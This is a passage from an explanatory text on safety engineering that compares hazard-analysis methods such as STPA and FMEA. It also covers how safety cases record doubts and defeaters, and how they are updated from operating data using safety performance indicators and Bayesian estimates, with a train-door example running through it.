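The differences in the number of requirements found and in the time taken were statistically significant. STPA took about 23% longer than FMEA and produced about 36% more requirements, so it produced slightly more requirements per minute. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

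Recall normally means the share of all the real requirements that a method found, but nobody knew how many there were. The three scores add up to 100%, so they seem to measure each method's share of a combined list. A group could raise its score by writing many minor requirements. The experiment produced only nine group results, all from students with little safety experience, and the STPA groups used almost all of the two hours available. The experiment is reasonable evidence that STPA prompts novices to think of more kinds of software problem, but it is weak evidence about what experts would find and does not support the claim that STPA is quicker.

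Most other comparisons are case studies. In one, described by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, Leveson and others applied STPA to an aircraft wheel braking system and compared the result with that of a standard aviation process, ARP 4761. STPA identified hazards that the standard process missed, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. Teikari, who reviewed four methods for nuclear control systems in 2014, also reported that in some systems STPA had found faults that traditional methods missed.

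In July 2014, under the heading *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a contributor to a safety mailing list raised a doubt about case studies by a method's own developers. Researchers often redo a well-known example with their improvement and show better results, and a common response is that anybody can improve a technique for one chosen example. But the contributor pointed out that many such papers together also suggest that the traditional method does miss things. Both points seem right. The case studies are good evidence that older analyses had gaps, but much weaker evidence that STPA would have fewer gaps on a system its supporters did not choose.

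A fairer test would give experienced teams the same budget and a system that has had accidents they haven't been told about. Leveson and Thomas report that in some cases analysts who had not been told about an accident found its cause only when they used STPA. Publishing those cases in full, including the false alarms, would make the argument much stronger.

### Cost, volume and when to stop

Sulaman and colleagues (2014), in *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, applied the method to a collision avoidance system and judged the effort moderate. The effort grows quickly on a large system. If a control structure has 30 commands, the four ways of being unsafe give 120 combinations to consider. With an average of one unsafe action per combination and five scenarios for each, the team has 600 scenarios. At 20 minutes each, simply reviewing them would take 200 hours. (These figures are invented, but the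 multiplication is built into the method.)

Leveson and Thomas propose ranking the results by the losses they trace to. This works if some scenarios could kill people and others could only delay a journey. It helps little with the train door, where almost everything traces to L-1. STPA also requires analysts to assume the worst case, so they may not drop an unsafe action because a safeguard exists or the conditions are rare. This is sensible when looking for hazards, since safeguards can fail, but it leaves a project manager with 600 entries and no way to tell which to fix first. The team needs a separate step to rank them, using frequency data where it has any and recorded judgement otherwise.

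Analysts also have no clear point at which to stop. Leveson and Thomas describe their four categories of unsafe control action as provably complete, meaning that any unsafe command will fall into one of them, but there is no complete list of the contexts in which a command could be unsafe. For example, a team that had only worked on underground railways would not think of wet leaves. A report from Sandia National Laboratories found that people had applied STPA without rigorous procedures, and addressed part of this problem by giving it a formal mathematical structure and a systematic procedure. A procedure can ensure that the team considers every combination in the model, but not that the model contains everything relevant.

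In practice, teams stop analysing when time runs out, so the record should list the commands and contexts they did not examine. The next team could then continue from there, and a reviewer could object if the omissions looked serious.

Baumgart and Punnekkat raise a more basic objection in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*. They think STPA is essentially suited to single, static systems and struggles with fleets of autonomous machines that work together. A fleet's control structure can change whenever a machine joins or leaves, but an STPA diagram shows only one arrangement. Repeating the analysis for every arrangement would multiply the volume problem. Researchers have nonetheless applied STPA to systems that change quickly, including advanced AI models in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025).

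### The Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), which maintains the GSN standard, has a working group on complex systems that builds on the Engineering X framework. In January 2025 it published *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Complex Systems v1*. *Through-life assurance* means keeping the justification for a system's safety valid from concept to disposal.

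The guidance starts from the position that traditional techniques cannot adequately analyse complex systems, partly because of emergent behaviour, and an appendix lists some of the techniques' inadequacies. SCSC describes other techniques that can "either replace or augment" the traditional ones throughout the system's life. For the train door, augmenting makes more sense, because the fault tree is still sound for broken wires and STPA adds the case of the sliding train.

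SCSC asks how anyone can justify operating a complex system when "the traditional assumptions are no longer valid". The argument in a safety case should therefore state those assumptions. If claim G1 rests on a fault tree alone, it depends on the assumption that H-017 arises only from component failures. If the team writes that assumption in its own node, an engineer who learns of LS-1 can mark that node with a cross, as with the assumption about drivers and the buzzer.

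The working group then tried its guidance on possible projects. *Complex Systems Guidance* (Hobbs and Parsons, 2025) reports that the trials and the writing produced surprises, which led the group to change the text. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) issued the revised version in February 2026 as *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems (v2.0)* (2026). The new title specifies "engineered" systems, although the concerns listed on the SCSC's *Safer Complex Systems Working Group (SCSWG)* page also include new systems that arise when people combine existing ones and then rely on the combination for safety.

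SCSC has continued to revise the guidance since then, issuing draft 2.1 in March 2026, draft 2.2 in May and draft 2.3 in June. A project that uses the guidance should therefore record which version it followed for each analysis, so that the team can tell which analyses to revisit when SCSC issues the next one.

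## Recording what is not known, 2011 to 2026

The STPA of the train door produced a new cause for the hazard log and a question, Q-1: how often do the wheels lock when the driver has already pressed the door release? A hazard log has no natural place for a question. An analyst can write it in the "further action" field, but it then has no owner or deadline of its own and may disappear when somebody closes the hazard.

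*Managing Epistemic Uncertainties in the Underlying Models of Safety Assessment* (Leong, 2018) gives the example of a safety audit before the Piper Alpha disaster, which concluded that the platform's fire-fighting system needed deeper analysis. Nobody gave the work priority or followed it up, and the system's failure was one reason the fire spread. Leong accepts that tracking the question might not have got the analysis done in time, but it would have made the question harder to forget.

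### Doubts, assumptions and accepted risks

Safety engineers distinguish random variation (*aleatory* uncertainty) from lack of knowledge (*epistemic* uncertainty). More work reduces only the lack of knowledge. An engineer who tests a thousand sensor wires can learn how often they break, but still can't predict which wire will break next. A fault tree represents randomness well because every branch can have a probability, but it doesn't show when a branch is missing.

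Lack of knowledge does not by itself make a system more dangerous. Leong cites eight Chinook helicopters that Britain's Ministry of Defence ordered from Boeing in 1995 without buying access to the software source code. Lack of access did not make the helicopters less safe, but it meant the ministry's analysts could not be confident in their assessment of them.

People can respond to a gap in several easily confused ways. Suppose bad weather stops a flight trial after three of its four planned profiles. How the aircraft handles in the fourth is an *open uncertainty* until somebody flies that profile or decides to do without the result. If the team writes "the aircraft handles normally in the fourth profile" and carries on, it has made an *assumption*. If an official with the right authority considers what could go wrong and lets the aircraft enter service anyway, that is an *accepted risk*.

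Leong recommends keeping doubts on record beside the assumptions they concern. For example, a team might assume that operators will use a system only in the conditions of its trial. Unless the team also records that it doesn't know how many hours a day the system will run, nobody may think to repeat the trial when the working day turns out to be longer than the trial.

### Four ways to record a doubt

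Since about 2011, researchers have developed several ways to make doubts part of the safety argument.

| Method | Who developed it | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance deficits | Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly, John Knight and Patrick Graydon, 2011 | A gap in knowledge, the step of the argument it weakens, and the reason why any remaining gap is tolerable |
| Eliminative argumentation | John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University | A reason for doubt, what it attacks, and the evidence or reasoning that eliminates it |
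| Assurance 2.0 | Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby | A defeater, a smaller argument about whether it is true, and the outcome |
| Counter-arguments in GSN | Safety-Critical Systems Club, in the 2021 standard | A challenge, the element it challenges, and whether that element is defeated |

An *assurance deficit* is any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence in a claim. The interlock test on the train door, for example, used a test rig instead of a real train. The team marks the link between the test and the claim, and attaches a separate confidence argument for why results from the rig should hold on the train. Hawkins later used the same kind of confidence argument in the York method.

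Eliminative argumentation treats confidence as something a team earns by removing reasons for doubt. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes its three kinds of defeater. Two are the rebutting and undercutting challenges of the York method, and the third, undermining, questions the evidence itself. For the interlock test, they might be:

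- *Rebutting*: the hardware lock may seize in the open position.
- *Undermining*: the rig may report "locked" when the lock is only half engaged.
- *Undercutting*: the lock held at 12 tested speeds, but it might still fail at a speed in between.

Goodenough and his colleagues expressed confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified, such as 2 out of 3, which is not a probability. A team that has eliminated two trivial doubts and left a fatal one open gets the same score as a team that has eliminated the fatal doubt and left one trivial doubt open. Either team can also raise its score by adding easy doubts and eliminating them.

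The software company BlackBerry QNX added this approach to its GSN diagrams. Its *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* explains that engineers have to record all their doubts and argue that the system is unsafe. Their confirmation bias then works in favour of safety, because people looking for danger tend to find it. This neatly answers Leveson's objection, although it comes from the company's own account and not from a comparison with its earlier practice.

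Assurance 2.0 is stricter about unfinished work. An uninvestigated defeater blocks the top claim, so the safety case is incomplete. The claim stands if the team refutes the defeater, but if they confirm it, they have to change the argument or the system, unless the flaw is small enough to accept as a *residual doubt*. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this rule to every potential defeater.

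Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents to errors in the requirements or in the work behind them. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, nobody had dealt properly with a fault in a single sensor. Testing against the requirements will not reveal that a requirement is wrong, so somebody has to look for such doubts early and write them down.

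Kelly and McDermid's change procedure had no obvious starting point for a reader who found a bad step in the reasoning. With GSN's counter-arguments, the reader can now draw the objection in the diagram and, if it succeeds, mark the step as defeated.

Engineers were questioning their own work before these notations existed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that all safety engineers ask whether their arguments are valid, but often deal with the answers implicitly. Later readers then can't see what the engineers considered. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that flaws in safety cases can produce unwarranted confidence, and links several aviation incidents partly to such flaws.

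All four methods are mainly ways to argue. They record why a doubt matters and whether anyone has answered it, but not who is working on the answer or when it is due, which a project team also needs to know.

### Leong's method

Leong argued in his York thesis, co-supervised by Kelly, that analysts overlook some doubts and discard others because they do not look dangerous at the time. His three principles were to identify doubts, document them, and track and address them throughout the system's life. He turned these into three steps, called Target, Analysis and Goal, which a team adds to whatever hazard analysis it already uses.

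The analyst takes a cause and an effect from the hazard analysis and searches a list of prompts for other ways one might influence the other. Leong collected the list's 300-plus possible mechanisms, such as fatigue, corrosion and conflicting requirements, from the safety literature. They are grouped under six headings (human, organisation, technology, process, information and environment) and 15 subheadings. If the analyst can neither confirm nor rule out a link, they record it as a doubt.

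**Analysis.** The team scores each doubt from 0 to 1 on four scales. *Criticality* combines how likely the problem is to cause harm with how serious the harm would be. *Complexity* and *novelty* measure how hard the subject is to understand and how little experience the team has of it. The last scale measures the lack of people, skills and time to investigate, so 1 means that few resources are available. The expected effort is the average of the last three:

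> expected effort = (complexity + novelty + lack of resources) ÷ 3

The team then plots criticality against effort and uses the chart to decide what to investigate first.

The team writes an action plan by answering 15 questions about what to monitor, who will monitor it and how, which findings should trigger a response, and who will decide on that response.

### One doubt from the Yongwen railway accident

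On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train, D301, ran into the back of another, D3115, on the Yongwen line in eastern China. The collision killed 40 people and injured 172. An hour earlier, lightning had blown a fuse in the control centre at Wenzhou South station. Because of a design flaw, the equipment kept showing the track as clear, the last state it had recorded before the fuse blew. D3115 later stopped on that stretch of track, and the control centre let D301 follow it.

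Researchers at Beihang University had applied STPA to the accident. Leong added his method to their analysis and tried to ignore what investigators had since learned about the cause.

The Beihang analysis linked a failed component, which gives the computer false information about whether a track is occupied, to a wrong signal to trains. Leong put the failed component under "technology" and the wrong signal under "information". He searched the prompts and chose "software", which raised the question of whether the software could recognise a faulty input and respond safely. The analysis did not contain the answer, so he recorded the software's behaviour during signal faults as a doubt.

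He found three other doubts in the same way and scored all four:

| Doubt | Criticality | Complexity | Novelty | Lack of resources | Expected effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software behaviour during signal faults | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Human intervention during signal faults | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Fatigue among maintenance workers | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| Infrastructure support from the Shanghai Railway Bureau | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.37 |

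Leong suggested one strategy for using these scores, which was to start with doubts that are critical and easy to investigate. The team would then investigate fatigue first and the software doubt after it, though with more resources. The software doubt was the most critical and the closest to the real cause of the crash. Leong allowed for other strategies, and a better one would be to start on the most critical doubt immediately, even if it will take the longest to settle.

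The scores are also partly circular. To judge how critical the software doubt is, the team has to estimate how likely the software is to cause harm, which is largely what the team does not know. Leong described the answers behind the fatigue score as fictional, and the other scores are his own judgements, so the table demonstrates the procedure rather than measuring the railway's risks.

The action plan for the software doubt had software engineers study the manuals and, if necessary, watch the software running. They would report to a monthly safety forum. If they found software that endangered trains, or software that could make a signal fault safe, they would immediately send an incident report to the railway bureau's safety committee, which would decide what to do. If they found nothing within two months, the committee would have to choose a different plan.

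Leong also considered what the engineers might find next. If they found a preliminary document that described a protective function, they would keep the doubt open until the final document confirmed that the function existed. If they found that two subcontractors had written conflicting software, they would need to start a new investigation. They would stop tracking only when they had eliminated the doubt or were confident that the risk was acceptable without further tracking.

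This demonstration is useful, but it is weak evidence that the method would have prevented the crash. Leong knew what kind of accident he was analysing, and he chose "software" from a list of over 300 mechanisms. He accepted that STPA alone might have raised all four doubts, though less systematically. A fair test of the method, like a fair test of STPA, would need analysts who did not know about the accident.

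### What practitioners thought

Leong interviewed seven safety specialists, three from Singapore's air force and four from its defence agency, all with at least five years' experience. He showed them the Yongwen example, discussed it with each, usually for one and a half to two hours, and asked them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The participants did not think safety assessments managed lack of knowledge well (average 2.4), and most strongly agreed that the prompts could reveal doubts they would otherwise overlook. They were divided on whether using the prompts was practical (average 3.0). The more experienced participants were more sceptical, as were those from the air force. Overall, participants thought the scoring was more practical than the prompts (average 4.1).

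Some objected that they did not need priorities, because their organisations expected them to eliminate or mitigate every safety concern as soon as anyone identified it. Leong replied that an analyst who has to resolve everything may subconsciously drop a doubt that would be hard to resolve.

Seven people are too few for the averages to mean much, and Leong used them only as a rough guide. The participants were also judging a colleague's method in front of him, and had to imagine using it because none had tried it on a project. Leong acknowledged that people tend to agree with statements to please whoever is asking. The complaints in the interviews are stronger evidence, because the participants had no social reason to make them.

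The air force and the defence agency then began to adapt the method. For an engineering test, they cut the list of over 300 mechanisms to 17 prompts. These did not include the "software" prompt that had produced the most critical Yongwen doubt, although one of the new questions was about software versions. A shorter list is much more likely to be used, but any team that shortens it has to guess where its doubts will be.

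### The argument for CERN's machine protection system

The Large Hadron Collider's machine protection system has to prevent unstable particle beams from damaging the accelerator. One part detects dangerous beam losses and requests a *beam dump*, which removes the beam. Critical Systems Labs' *Review of the CERN LHC Beam Loss Monitoring System* (2011) called this part a single point of failure, meaning that its failure to request a dump could by itself lead to catastrophic damage. A doubt about this part therefore casts doubt on the claim that the whole protection system works.

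Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian safety consultancy, later worked with university researchers on an eliminative argument for the machine protection system. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, describes the argument, which has 509 nodes and took about three months to write. Most published safety arguments are small teaching examples, so this is an unusually realistic test of the method. *CoDefeater* (2024) extracted 103 defeaters from the argument for its experiments, so at least a fifth of the nodes are doubts.

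Some of these doubts were not in the documents the team had used to write the argument. The team checked the argument with experts at CERN and published it. In an eliminative argument, the authors answer each doubt with evidence or further reasoning, and any doubt they can't answer stays in the diagram as a residual risk. Engineers have also used the method on the same protection system to choose quantities to monitor in operation.

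A doubt missing from the documents is not necessarily a fault in the system, because CERN's engineers may have considered it years earlier without writing it down. In that case, the argument has preserved their reasoning for their successors, which is valuable for a machine that will run for decades, but it has not made the accelerator safer today.

The authors judged the cost of the argument negligible compared with the cost of developing the protection system. This comparison is generous, because almost any review would cost little compared with a particle accelerator. A more informative test would be to give a second team three months to review the same documents without eliminative argumentation, and then compare the doubts each team found.

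### A sample record

*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording a doubt. The form has fields for the affected claim, the underlying assumptions, the severity, the reviewers' expertise, the event that triggers the problem, the monitoring and the residual risk. It has no separate fields for an owner, a review date or a rule for closure, so the example below adds them.

Suppose that the train door's supplier adds a radar that measures speed over the track, so that the control unit no longer relies only on the wheels. This addresses the problem of the sliding train but creates a new doubt, because the supplier has tested the radar only on dry track. Leong describes the same pattern in flight trials. An experienced pilot shows that an aircraft can fly a certain profile, and the team then has to ask whether a junior pilot could do it too. (The details of the record are invented.)

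| Field | Entry Q-2, version 3 |
|---|---|
| Doubt | The radar may read zero while the train is sliding on wet leaves |
| Type | Lack of knowledge, which tests can reduce |
| Raised by | Independent reviewer, 9 October 2026 |
| Affected records | Claim G1.4, cause C-034, hazard H-017 |
| Related doubt | Q-1: how often do the wheels lock after the driver has pressed the release? |
| Consequence if true | The doors may unlock on a moving train |
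| Owner | Operator's fleet engineer |
| Who may accept it | Operator's safety director, with written advice from an independent reviewer |
| Evidence that would settle it | 300 test slides on wet leaves, with a separate instrument to measure the true speed |
| Control until then | A guard releases the doors after checking by eye that the train has stopped |
| Triggers for early review | A false zero in service, new radar software, or a new route |
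| Review date | 11 January 2027 |
| Rule for closure | Close as refuted after 300 slides without a false zero. After any false zero, treat the doubt as confirmed, change the design and restart the tests. The entry stays open if the review date passes |
| Status | Open: 120 slides completed, no false zeros |

The target of 300 slides comes from the earlier figures. The operator's provisional answer to Q-1 is that a wheel lock and an early release coincide about once in 200,000 operating hours. If the radar is wrong in fewer than 1 slide in 100, the doors will unlock during a slide less than once in 20 million hours. That is half the rate that H-017 allows for hardware failures, which the team also uses as its limit here. If the radar were wrong in 1 slide in 100, it would have only about a 5% chance of giving 300 correct readings in a row.

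The calculation assumes that wheel locks and early releases are unrelated. If the team can't answer Q-1 any better, it could assume the worst case, that the driver has pressed the release early every time the wheels lock. The radar would then have to be ten times as reliable, and the team would need 3,000 slides to show it. Getting a better answer to Q-1 from the trains' data recorders would be much cheaper. Because the two records cite each other, the fleet engineer can see this before booking the test track.

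### When to accept a doubt

It makes sense to accept a doubt if no plausible answer would change the decision. For example, if the doors stayed safely shut even when the radar was wrong half the time, nobody would need 300 slides to measure the radar's accuracy. Accepting a doubt can also be reasonable if the possible harm is small, or if a temporary control would protect people while the answer was wrong.

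The high cost of investigating a doubt is a weaker reason for accepting it. Cost may justify this if the worst outcome is a delayed train, but if people could die, the operator should first consider restricting how it uses the system.

The person who accepts a doubt should not be the person who has to resolve it. The fleet engineer will have other work and a good reason to want Q-2 closed. Under the Ministry of Defence's rule for hazards, the safety management plan names who may accept each category of risk. This rule works equally well for doubts. The record should also state why that person accepted the doubt and what would reopen it.

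Doubts that are individually acceptable can add up to a serious problem. Suppose a safety case has 20 residual doubts, each with an independent 2% chance of turning out to be a serious flaw. The chance of at least one such flaw is about 33%. Whoever approves the safety case therefore needs to see the whole list, not only the latest addition.

Critics can fairly object that doubts never end. If the radar passes 300 slides, someone can ask whether the instrument that measured the true speed was accurate, and then whether the laboratory that calibrated it was competent. Eliminative argumentation marks the end of a line of reasoning with a *terminator*. One kind applies when an inference is purely logical and so leaves no room for doubt. Few questions about trains can be settled by logic alone, so in practice people stop when they judge, perhaps wrongly, that another answer would make no difference.

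A team can estimate how many doubts it has missed by having two groups list doubts about the same system without consulting each other. If one group lists 40, the other lists 30 and 20 are on both lists, the second group has found half of the first group's doubts. If it has also found half of all the doubts, there are about 60 in total. Together the groups have listed 50 different doubts, so about 10 are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because engineers with similar training tend to think of the same things.

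A rule that every doubt must be resolved before a system enters service can also discourage people from raising doubts, as Leong suspected. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* keeps the strict rule for deployment but recommends a quick way to investigate defeaters that emerge afterwards, starting with the most significant. Teams could use a similar approach before deployment by allowing limited use while a doubt is open, provided a temporary control is in place and the permission expires on a fixed date. The reviewer who raised Q-2 would then delay only the driver-operated doors rather than the whole train, and would have less reason to keep quiet next time.

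## Updating safety cases from operating data, 2015 to 2026

Using a system answers some of the open questions about it. A railway whose trains record every press of the door release learns more about Q-1 each day. But this data helps only if somebody compares it with the claims that depend on it.

In 2015 Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York proposed the *dynamic safety case* in their paper *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. Software continuously checks the safety case's argument against operating data and either updates the argument or flags it for an engineer to review. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney called a good safety case "an active document you use to govern your activities".

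### How a dynamic safety case works

The three researchers took their example from aviation. *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, a set of slides by Habli based on the paper, shows pages from the Boeing 757's quick reference handbook, first as printed and then with notes that pilots had added. A safety case that cites the printed pages may describe a procedure that crews no longer follow exactly.

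The lifecycle has four steps:

1. Identify: engineers list the gaps in the argument's support and choose something measurable that would show whether each gap matters.
2. Monitor: software collects those measurements, along with incident reports and maintenance records.
3. Analyse: software compares the data with thresholds and updates the confidence in each affected claim.
4. Respond: people or software change the system, the way people operate it, or the argument.

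Rules written in advance determine how the software responds to the data. One of Habli's sample rules covers arguments that assume traffic density (in aviation, the number of aircraft sharing a piece of airspace) stays below a limit. When the density reaches that limit, the software removes the parts of the argument that depend on the assumption. Under another rule, when confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, the software finds the evidence behind the claim and creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect that evidence.

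Software can remove a branch automatically because the author decided beforehand that it was worthless without the assumption. People still have to choose which gaps to monitor, set the thresholds, judge the evidence and find a repair. They should also decide in advance whether aircraft may keep flying while a claim has no support. The software should archive the removed branch, just as people keep hazard-log entries, because the traffic may thin out again.

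### Indicators tied to claims

The proposal did not specify how to choose the measurements. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires developers to use *safety performance indicators* (SPIs). According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard covers products that operate without human intervention and prescribes the topics their safety cases must address.

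*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that an SPI needs a measured quantity, a threshold and a claim in the safety case. If the measurement does not meet the threshold, the claim is false. A *key performance indicator* (KPI) may have nothing to do with safety. For example, how smoothly a car takes corners matters to passengers but may be a poor guide to its crash rate. Even a sensor's rate of missed objects is not an SPI by itself, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the car drives.

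The train door gives some further examples, with invented thresholds.

| Measurement | Threshold | Claim it tests | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time the doors take to open | 3 seconds | None | KPI |
| How often the wheels lock | None yet | None yet | Useful data for Q-1, but not an SPI |
| Share of stops at which the driver presses the release early | 1 in 10 | Drivers rarely press early, as the estimate for the sliding train assumes | Leading SPI |
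| Number of doors that unlock above 5 km/h | 0 | G1: a door cannot unlock in motion | Lagging SPI |

A *lagging* indicator counts harmful or dangerous events that have already happened, while a *leading* indicator is meant to warn of them beforehand. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) note that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. The standard also highly recommends comparing predictions from leading indicators with later data from lagging ones, so that engineers can recalibrate the predictions. Its configuration management rules tie each set of SPI data to the product version it came from, so a year of good results from door software build 2.3 is not automatically evidence for build 2.4.

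In 2023, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy proposed that engineers choose what to monitor by starting from possible challenges to each claim and asking what evidence of each challenge would appear in operation. The defeaters in the safety argument can therefore also guide monitoring. For example, to check the doubt "drivers may cancel the buzzer by reflex", engineers can count cancellations made within half a second.

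Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false even while its safety performance indicator (SPI) is within its threshold. Suppose the door control unit counts unlocks above 5 km/h using its own wheel sensors. When the train slides on wet leaves with its wheels locked, the sensors read zero, so the unit unlocks the doors and records a normal stop. The same wrong reading causes the unlock and keeps it out of the count, so the count needs an independent measurement of speed, such as satellite positioning.

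A broken threshold can also mislead if the claim is about a rate. The 2021 definition gives the example of a fleet that is allowed one incident of some kind per 100 million km. One incident does not show that the safety case is wrong, because it may be the one the budget allows. Even two are weak evidence, because a fleet whose true rate was exactly on budget would still have about a 26% chance of two or more incidents in 100 million km. Engineers have to choose a threshold that separates a real problem from bad luck, and may need data from the whole fleet to do so.

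### Denney and Pai's framework

An SPI shows which claim is in doubt but not how much more dangerous the system has become. Denney and Pai (2024) addressed this in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* by connecting indicators to a model of how accidents happen. They focused mainly on *practical drift*, in which people relax one precaution after another to improve performance. Because no accident follows, everyone thinks the system is as safe as before.

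The model, called a *safety architecture*, consists of linked *bow tie diagrams*. On the left of each diagram are the threats that could start an accident. They lead to a hazard in the middle, called the *top event*, and from there to the consequences on the right. Barriers stand along the paths. Each barrier has an *integrity*, which is the probability that it works when needed. In the simplest case, with one threat and barriers that fail independently, the calculation is:

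> probability of the accident = probability of the threat × (1 − integrity of barrier 1) × (1 − integrity of barrier 2) × …

The example is an aircraft that taxis itself along a wet runway at dusk, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. The threats include a controller malfunction and obscured runway markings. The top event is straying too far from the centreline, and the consequence is running off the side of the runway. Four barriers protect against the top event, including one that disengages the neural network when it can't be trusted. A fifth barrier, emergency braking, acts after the top event.

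The team first sets a target, such as one excursion per million taxi operations, and divides it among the scenarios. Denney and Pai suppose that one operation in ten takes place in these wet, dark conditions, and allow one excursion per 100,000 such operations. That uses up the whole target, so a real project would need a stricter limit to allow for excursions in all the other conditions.

Before service, the disengagement barrier worked in 24 of 32 flight tests. Airport staff then let the network stay engaged for longer so that aircraft would clear the runway faster, and the barrier failed four times in ten operations. Denney and Pai insist on counting these failures against the original requirement. If the airport also relaxed the definition of a failure, the data would no longer show the drift.

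A *Beta distribution* represents what the team knows about each probability. Its two numbers work like counts of successes and failures for the barrier, and of operations with and without the problem for the markings.

| Quantity | Before service | After ten operations |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of the disengagement barrier | Beta(24, 8), mean 0.750 | Beta(30, 12), mean 0.714 |
| Probability of obscured markings | Beta(10, 190), mean 0.050 | Beta(14, 196), mean 0.067 |
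| Probability of a runway excursion | 1.6 in 100,000 | 2.4 in 100,000 |

The *risk ratio* is the new accident probability divided by the approved one, here about 1.5. The excursion stays in the same category of the risk matrix, so a reviewer looking only at the category would see no change. In the next step of the example, the airport relaxes emergency braking too. The probability rises to about 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the approved level, and exceeds the target, even if no aircraft has left the runway. Plotting the ratio over time would show the drift earlier.

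The example seems to count demands on the barrier inconsistently. It treats the six operations without a failure as six successes for the barrier, but adds only four cases of obscured markings. If the barrier worked six times, the markings must have been obscured in all ten operations, and the new probability of obscured markings would be 0.095. If the markings were obscured only four times, the barrier failed every time, and its integrity would be 0.667. Either correction gives a higher risk than the example does. A team using this method should record each demand on a barrier as well as each failure.

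The framework's argument works backwards from each consequence, with claims that the barriers are effective and that the threats are as rare as the model assumes. The framework also requires every number in these claims to have an indicator, and every indicator to be used in the argument.

### A brake that fails too often

Suppose that an airport runs driverless shuttles between its terminals. About once in ten years, each shuttle's normal brake lets it overshoot its stopping point, and a backup brake should then stop it before it hits the end wall. The safety case assumes that the backup brake fails once in 100 demands. The expected accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per shuttle per year, and the target is 0.002. (These details are invented.)

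The starting distribution, called the *prior*, is Beta(1, 99). The failures come first here, unlike in the barrier figures above. Its mean is 1 in 100, and it carries the same weight as 100 tests with one failure. Real overshoots are too rare to be much use, so depot staff test the backup brakes 200 times, and they fail six times. To update the distribution, the analyst adds the new counts:

> Beta(1 + 6, 99 + 194) = Beta(7, 293)
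>
> mean = 7 ÷ 300 = 0.023
>
> accident rate = 0.1 × 0.023 = 0.0023 per shuttle per year

The new rate is above the target, so the software changes the status of the claim "a shuttle hits the end wall no more than 0.002 times a year" from "supported" to "open" and creates a task for an engineer. Under this model, the probability that the true rate is above the target has risen from about 14% to 61%. This does not prove the claim false, but the probability is far too high for a claim meant to justify carrying passengers.

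The team could have calculated the threshold before the tests, much as in a safety contract. Five failures in 200 tests would make the estimate equal to the target, so the SPI can be "no more than five failures in 200 tests".

The result depends heavily on the prior. Each row below uses the same six failures.

| Prior | Weight of the prior | Updated distribution | Accidents per shuttle per year | Claim |
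|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), which treats all failure rates as equally likely | 2 tests | Beta(7, 195) | 0.0035 | Reopened |
| Beta(1, 99) | 100 tests | Beta(7, 293) | 0.0023 | Reopened |
| Beta(2, 198) | 200 tests | Beta(8, 392) | 0.0020 | Exactly on the target |
| Beta(10, 990) | 1,000 tests | Beta(16, 1184) | 0.0013 | Still supported |

The last three priors all have a mean of 1 in 100, but a team that starts with Beta(10, 990) keeps its claim. This is reasonable if the supplier has tested the same brake about 1,000 times under similar loads, but not if an engineer chose the prior because it felt about right. The team should store the prior and its supporting evidence as a versioned artefact before any operating data arrive. Otherwise somebody who dislikes the result can adjust the prior until the result supports the claim.

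A separate check can reveal an overconfident prior. If the brake failed once in 100 demands, six or more failures in 200 tests would have only a 1.6% chance of occurring. A result that unlikely should prompt an investigation of the brakes, even if the updated safety case still supports the claim.

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a set of slides from the year before the framework paper, suggested how to respond to such results. If a barrier is worse than expected but the accident rate is still within its target, the team should improve the barrier. If the rate is above the target, the design is probably unsafe and the operator should stop and reassess it, so the choice of prior could determine whether the shuttles keep running.

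### Faster reactions to bad news

Adding counts also makes the estimate slow to react after a long good record. If the brakes had already passed thousands of tests, six sudden failures would barely move the average. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule designed to react faster to bad news.

Their method divides the opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. They tested it on a neural network that detects traffic cones around roadworks. Before the simulation, the network had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. In the simulation, software examines ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. With three violations in ten frames, the opinion about the indicator is:

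> belief = 7 ÷ (7 + 3 + 2) = 0.58
>
> disbelief = 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25
>
> uncertainty = 2 ÷ 12 = 0.17

The 2 is a fixed weight for uncertainty, and it matters less as frames accumulate. The software combines this opinion with the existing opinion about the claim, then moves some belief directly to disbelief because of the violations. In one simulated drive, the network missed several cones, probably because they hid one another. Belief in the claim dropped at once and then recovered slowly. Much of the uncertainty remained after a short night drive because the drive produced too little data.

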